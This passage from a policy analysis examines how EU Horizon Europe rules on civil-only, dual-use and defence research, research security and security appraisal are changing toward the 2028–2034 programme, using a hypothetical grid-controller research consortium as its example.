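Military bases have power grids too, so an army could buy D4, the hardened controller, from the Spanish company and install it with few changes. The sale would not make the research a military project. But if the partners had promised in their proposal to make D4 meet the army's requirements, they would probably have broken the civil-only rule.

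The Commission's guidance allows projects with both civilian and defence applications if they pursue only the civil ones. Press reports sometimes describe the rule too broadly. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that the present programme excludes projects with both kinds of application.

In 2018 the Commission proposed that the programme should focus on civil applications, "but not exclusively", according to a White Paper (a policy discussion document) it published in January 2024. The regulation that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2021 is stricter. Military research has its own programme, the European Defence Fund.

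The rule does little to prevent misuse, because it restricts a project's aims but not who can use the results. D3, the report on the Austrian operator's controller, is entirely civil in purpose, yet a hostile army could use it to plan an attack. The rule may even make the security check slightly worse, because applicants worried about eligibility have a reason to leave possible military uses out of the proposal, which would give the national experts less information.

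In September 2024, an expert group led by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese science minister, urged the EU to separate civil and dual-use research less strictly. *EU research and innovation for dual use, security and defence* (2025), a Council of the European Union discussion paper for ministers, quotes the group's two main reasons: technologies such as AI, drones and the internet have both civil and military users, and a modern army needs almost everything, including research on health and nutrition.

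Both points are true of what people can do with research, but the civil-only rule is about its aims. A nutrition study for hospital patients and one for soldiers in the field may rely on the same science and still have different goals, partners and test subjects. The argument also creates a problem for security checks, because if almost all research is dual-use, the label cannot help officials pick out the few projects that need a closer look.

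### The dispute over Israeli companies

Israel is associated with Horizon Europe, so its organisations take part on equivalent terms to EU organisations. On 28 July 2025, the Commission proposed to exclude them from new calls under the Accelerator of the European Innovation Council (EIC), which offers grants and investment to start-ups and small companies. Companies that already had an agreement would keep it. Chemistry World reported that Israeli universities could stay in collaborative projects.

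The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the partial suspension of the Agreement* (2025) gives human rights as the main reason for the suspension. It finds that Israel's conduct in Gaza violates human rights and humanitarian law, and so breaches an essential principle of Israel's association agreement with the EU. The association agreement gives priority to the responses to a breach that least disrupt the agreement itself.

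The Commission also explained that it chose the Accelerator because the scheme supports technologies close to the market, which companies are likely to put to use soon. The Accelerator's grants cover levels 6 to 8 on a nine-level scale of technology readiness. The proposal never uses the term "dual-use", but Chemistry World's article on it refers to emerging technologies with potential dual-use applications in cybersecurity, drones and AI.

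The products' closeness to the market makes more sense as a reason for excluding companies over their government's conduct in a war if some of the products could soon help an army. It would be a rather weak reason if the products were purely civil. Another, simpler explanation is that the Accelerator supports single companies, so a suspension would not break up any international consortium.

In written question E-003892/2025, Marc Botenga, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, pointed to an apparent contradiction between the proposal and the Commission's claim that all the research it funds is civil. The two are compatible, because a project with only civil aims can produce a drone that an army finds useful. But this makes the claim less reassuring than it sounds, since it means only that the EU does not fund research in order to help an army, and an army may still benefit.

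The proposal needed a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. When ambassadors discussed it on 29 July 2025, several said they were still analysing it. The Council does not seem to have adopted it. In its report on 2025, published in May 2026, the European Commission named the countries that joined the programme that year and did not mention a suspension.

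### From the White Paper to the research security recommendation

The White Paper of January 2024 defined dual-use as software and technology with the potential for both civil and military use. It discussed ways to fill the gap between EU programmes that fund only civil research and those that fund only defence research, but did not change any rules. The Commission consulted the public and published a summary of the responses in September 2024.

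In March 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to explore how to make the most of dual-use potential while keeping the next research programme civilian. The Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution of 11 March 2025* that stakeholders' views were changing with the international situation. It said it had considered options ranging from keeping the existing rule to allowing dual-use research throughout the civil part of the next programme.

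The reply bases this change of views on "further contacts with stakeholders". Outsiders cannot check these contacts as they can a public consultation. The Commission had also taken expert advice, including a report it published in 2025, *Making the most of EU Research and Innovation Investments: Rethinking dual use*. Opinion may well have shifted after three years of war in Ukraine, but the 2024 consultation could not have measured that shift.

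In the same month as the White Paper, the European Commission issued a separate *Proposal for a Council Recommendation on enhancing research security* (2024). It was meant to help universities deal with foreign interference and with partners who might use shared knowledge against the EU. The Council adopted the recommendation in May 2024. It isn't binding, and each member state decides how to carry it out.

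The Commission had considered a binding law but decided that it would be very hard to reconcile with academic freedom, universities' autonomy and the member states' own powers. In its view, much of the work concerns "grey zones" where cooperation with a foreign partner is legal but undesirable. In its proposal, the Commission invited governments to submit action plans within nine months and asked funders not to delay grants unnecessarily.

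The call for evidence received 56 contributions, almost 40% of them from academic or research institutions. The Commission concluded that its principles clearly appealed to the research community, but so few responses, collected over four weeks that included Christmas, are weak evidence for that.

Research security is easily confused with the security appraisal, but it is mainly about foreign states and the people who work for them, while the appraisal also covers criminals with no foreign connection. If the Dutch university in the example followed the recommendation, it would look carefully at an offer of cooperation from a foreign military academy. It might not ask whether D1, the methods paper, was safe to publish, even though the academy could read it for free once it was published.

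The European Commission's *Second biennial report on the implementation of the Global Approach* (2026) describes the recommendation as a sound basis for dealing with these risks. Its examples of action within Horizon Europe are mostly limits on who may take part, which covered 33 topics in 2023 and 2024 and 37 in 2025. It also mentions the Commission's right to object to a project's transfer of intellectual property to certain countries, but neither measure prevents a consortium from publishing an attack.

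### The 2025 exception for start-ups

In April 2025, three months before its proposal on Israel, the European Commission proposed opening the same EIC Accelerator to dual-use and defence companies. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text that autumn. Parliament adopted it on 16 December, and *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) followed three days later. The regulation is now in force.

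The European Parliament's *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* (2025) contains the operative wording, which makes two exceptions to Article 7(1):

- The Accelerator's ordinary support "may include potential dual-use applications, while advancing civilian application use".
- A separate scheme that buys shares in growing companies may support innovation in critical defence technologies, with dual-use potential encouraged "where appropriate".

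The Spanish company in the example could therefore apply to the Accelerator for funding to sell D4 to grid operators and military bases, but it would still have to advance the civil use. A company that wanted to make controllers only for armoured vehicles would have to apply to the second scheme. The example consortium as a whole gains nothing, because collaborative projects in the digital cluster must still be exclusively civil.

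The regulation presents this as a "targeted exception" that does not prejudge the next programme. As reasons, it cites the war in Europe and the difficulty small defence companies have finding investors. The lawmakers noted that the European Defence Fund does not invest directly in companies.

The new participation rules partly overlap with the dispute over Israel. The defence scheme admits only companies from the EU, Ukraine and the associated members of the European Economic Area, so Israeli companies cannot apply, whatever the Council decides about the suspension. For dual-use projects under the ordinary support, the Commission can limit a call to member states and selected associated countries.

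The amendment changes two articles of the Horizon Europe regulation, one on the EIC's finances and one on the Accelerator. It does not change Article 20, the legal basis for the security appraisal, so a start-up with a military customer in mind answers the same security questions as before. None of these questions is directly about what an ordinary army could do with the product.

The Commission must now include the exceptions when it monitors the programme, which could produce the first official count of dual-use projects in Horizon Europe. Like the Joint Research Centre's count for Horizon 2020, it would be a poor measure of how many projects are dangerous.

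### The proposal for 2028–2034

The next programme, also to be called Horizon Europe, is due to start on 1 January 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says in its introduction that the programme "may support dual-use actions". The proposed budget is €175 billion, roughly double the present one.

Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for research, put it more strongly at the launch in July 2025, saying the programme would be "open to dual use by default". According to Science|Business, earlier plans had confined dual-use projects to the EIC.

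#### Reactions and negotiations

Reactions in Parliament were mixed. Eszter Lakos, a member of the centre-right European People's Party, called dual-use research a necessity. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, wondered whether the bigger budget was "such a great gift" if it came with limits on how researchers work. Science|Business' *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification* reports his comment, along with fears about academic freedom and more bureaucracy. In October 2025, members of Parliament's research committee raised dual use again with Zaharieva, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*.

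Research ministers were more favourable but cautious. The discussion paper for their September 2025 meeting called the change "a sensitive matter" and listed the handling of sensitive data among the issues to consider. Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme* reports that they accepted dual-use projects in a limited and reasoned way.

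Nine months later, the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), dated 24 June, went further than "may support" by proposing to commit the programme to a "dual-use by design approach". Some calls would be only for dual-use technologies, and applicants to open calls could also propose dual-use activities. The text went to ministers as a partial general approach, a negotiating position that leaves some provisions open, including the budget.

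CESAER (2026), an association of universities of science and technology, published its own proposed amendments in March 2026 to complement a joint set from December. Parliament and the Council must agree on one text before it can become law, and there seems to be no final regulation yet.

#### What would change in the security rules

The table compares the present rules with the recitals and opening articles of the two drafts. Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not create duties by themselves.

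| | Present programme | Commission, July 2025 | Council, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aims | Only in the EIC Accelerator | Dual-use allowed | Special dual-use calls, and dual-use allowed in open calls |
| Self-assessment | Form for every applicant | Recitals do not mention it | "Where appropriate", with an initial security management plan |
| Scrutiny by national experts | Under Article 20 | Recitals mention restricting participation, protecting results and a risk-based approach | The same, plus "research security measures" |
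| Classified grants | Commission decisions of 2015 and 2021 | Recitals do not mention them | Recitals do not mention them |
| Open science | Open publications, and open data with exceptions | Duties adjustable for economic security | Open access extended to "other results", duties adjustable for strategic interests |

The security management plan could be the biggest change for applicants. The Council's text says only that the plan would identify any security issues. If it resembled the longer security section that applicants under flagged topics now complete, the national experts would have a proper list of sensitive outputs from the start, even for a project like the example.

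Requiring a plan from every applicant would also be far more expensive than the present yes/no table. If each plan took three working days, the plans would cost around €31 million a year, compared with about €640,000 for the table. The Commission could avoid this by interpreting "where appropriate" to mean that only applicants who declare a risk need a plan. However, the present law uses the same words about the self-assessment, and the Commission made that form compulsory for everybody.

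The Commission wants to cut the maximum time from application deadline to grant from eight months to seven. This simplification isn't about security, but it could shorten the security review. If the scientific evaluation still takes five months, the review would have to fit into about two months instead of three.

The other is a move to fewer and broader topics, with more freedom for applicants. Flagging works best when a topic is narrow. If the Commission flagged a broad topic on trustworthy AI, teams working on harmless subjects would also face scrutiny, but if it didn't, even more would depend on what applicants declare.

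Classified grants would probably change least. The four secrecy levels, the clearances and the rules for computers come from separate decisions, which do not expire with the programme. A consortium producing a report like D3 in 2029 would need a safe and an isolated computer much like those required today, unless the EU adopts its proposed common law on information security first.

Under the current open-science rules, partners must justify withholding data but can keep software and models closed without giving a reason. The Council's text would have the programme encourage open science by ensuring open access to "research data and other results", with access as open as possible and as closed as necessary. "Results" includes practically everything a project produces, so if the detailed rules follow this wording, the partners might have to justify keeping the weights of D4 closed.

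Both drafts would also let the Commission use a work programme or grant agreement to adjust the duties to share results. The Commission's draft gives economic security as an example of a reason to do so, and the Council's adds technological sovereignty and resilience. Neither lists misuse by criminals. If lawmakers added it, a consortium with a dangerous dataset would have a clearer exemption.

### More restrictions or better reviewers

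The special dual-use calls could lead to more restrictions on AI safety research. Armies want AI that withstands tampering, so robustness research would suit these calls. The Commission would probably flag most of these calls, since it has flagged even its civil cybersecurity topics for 2026 and 2027. Projects would also be more likely to test military systems, whose weaknesses are much easier to classify than those of a commercial chatbot.

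Larger budgets may also draw researchers towards security and defence work. The Commission's proposal sets aside €6.4 billion for research on security, defence industry and space, compared with €1.3 billion for the present civil security cluster. This comparison exaggerates the increase because space now belongs to the digital cluster. Even so, a team that studies attacks on AI might find that the best-funded calls restrict publication the most. Some German universities have committed to civil research and could not easily apply to a dual-use call.

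The hope is that openness about military uses will improve the checks. Applicants would no longer have a reason to play these uses down, so the national experts would get a more honest description of each project. Special calls would also group similar proposals, so the Commission could recruit a few AI security experts to advise on all of them. In its text, the Council asks the Commission for guidance and support to make research security requirements consistent and proportionate.

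So far the drafts offer more support for the first expectation. They name several new grounds for restricting participation and results, but their recitals do not require security reviewers to understand AI. The Council's recital on AI covers responsible use of AI in research and the quality of proposals, and does not mention dangerous findings. Its requirement for "professionally competent" reviewing concerns the evaluation of proposals in general. The Commission could add AI specialists to the security review in the present programme without a new law.

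The checks on a consortium like the one in the example would depend on which call it chose in 2028. In an open call without a flag, it could mention military bases as possible users of D4 and would otherwise face roughly the same procedure as now. In a dual-use call, its proposal would almost certainly go to the national experts, who might know the subject better but would also have more reasons to restrict the results. The partners could reasonably prefer the open call, especially if their doctoral students need publications to finish their degrees.
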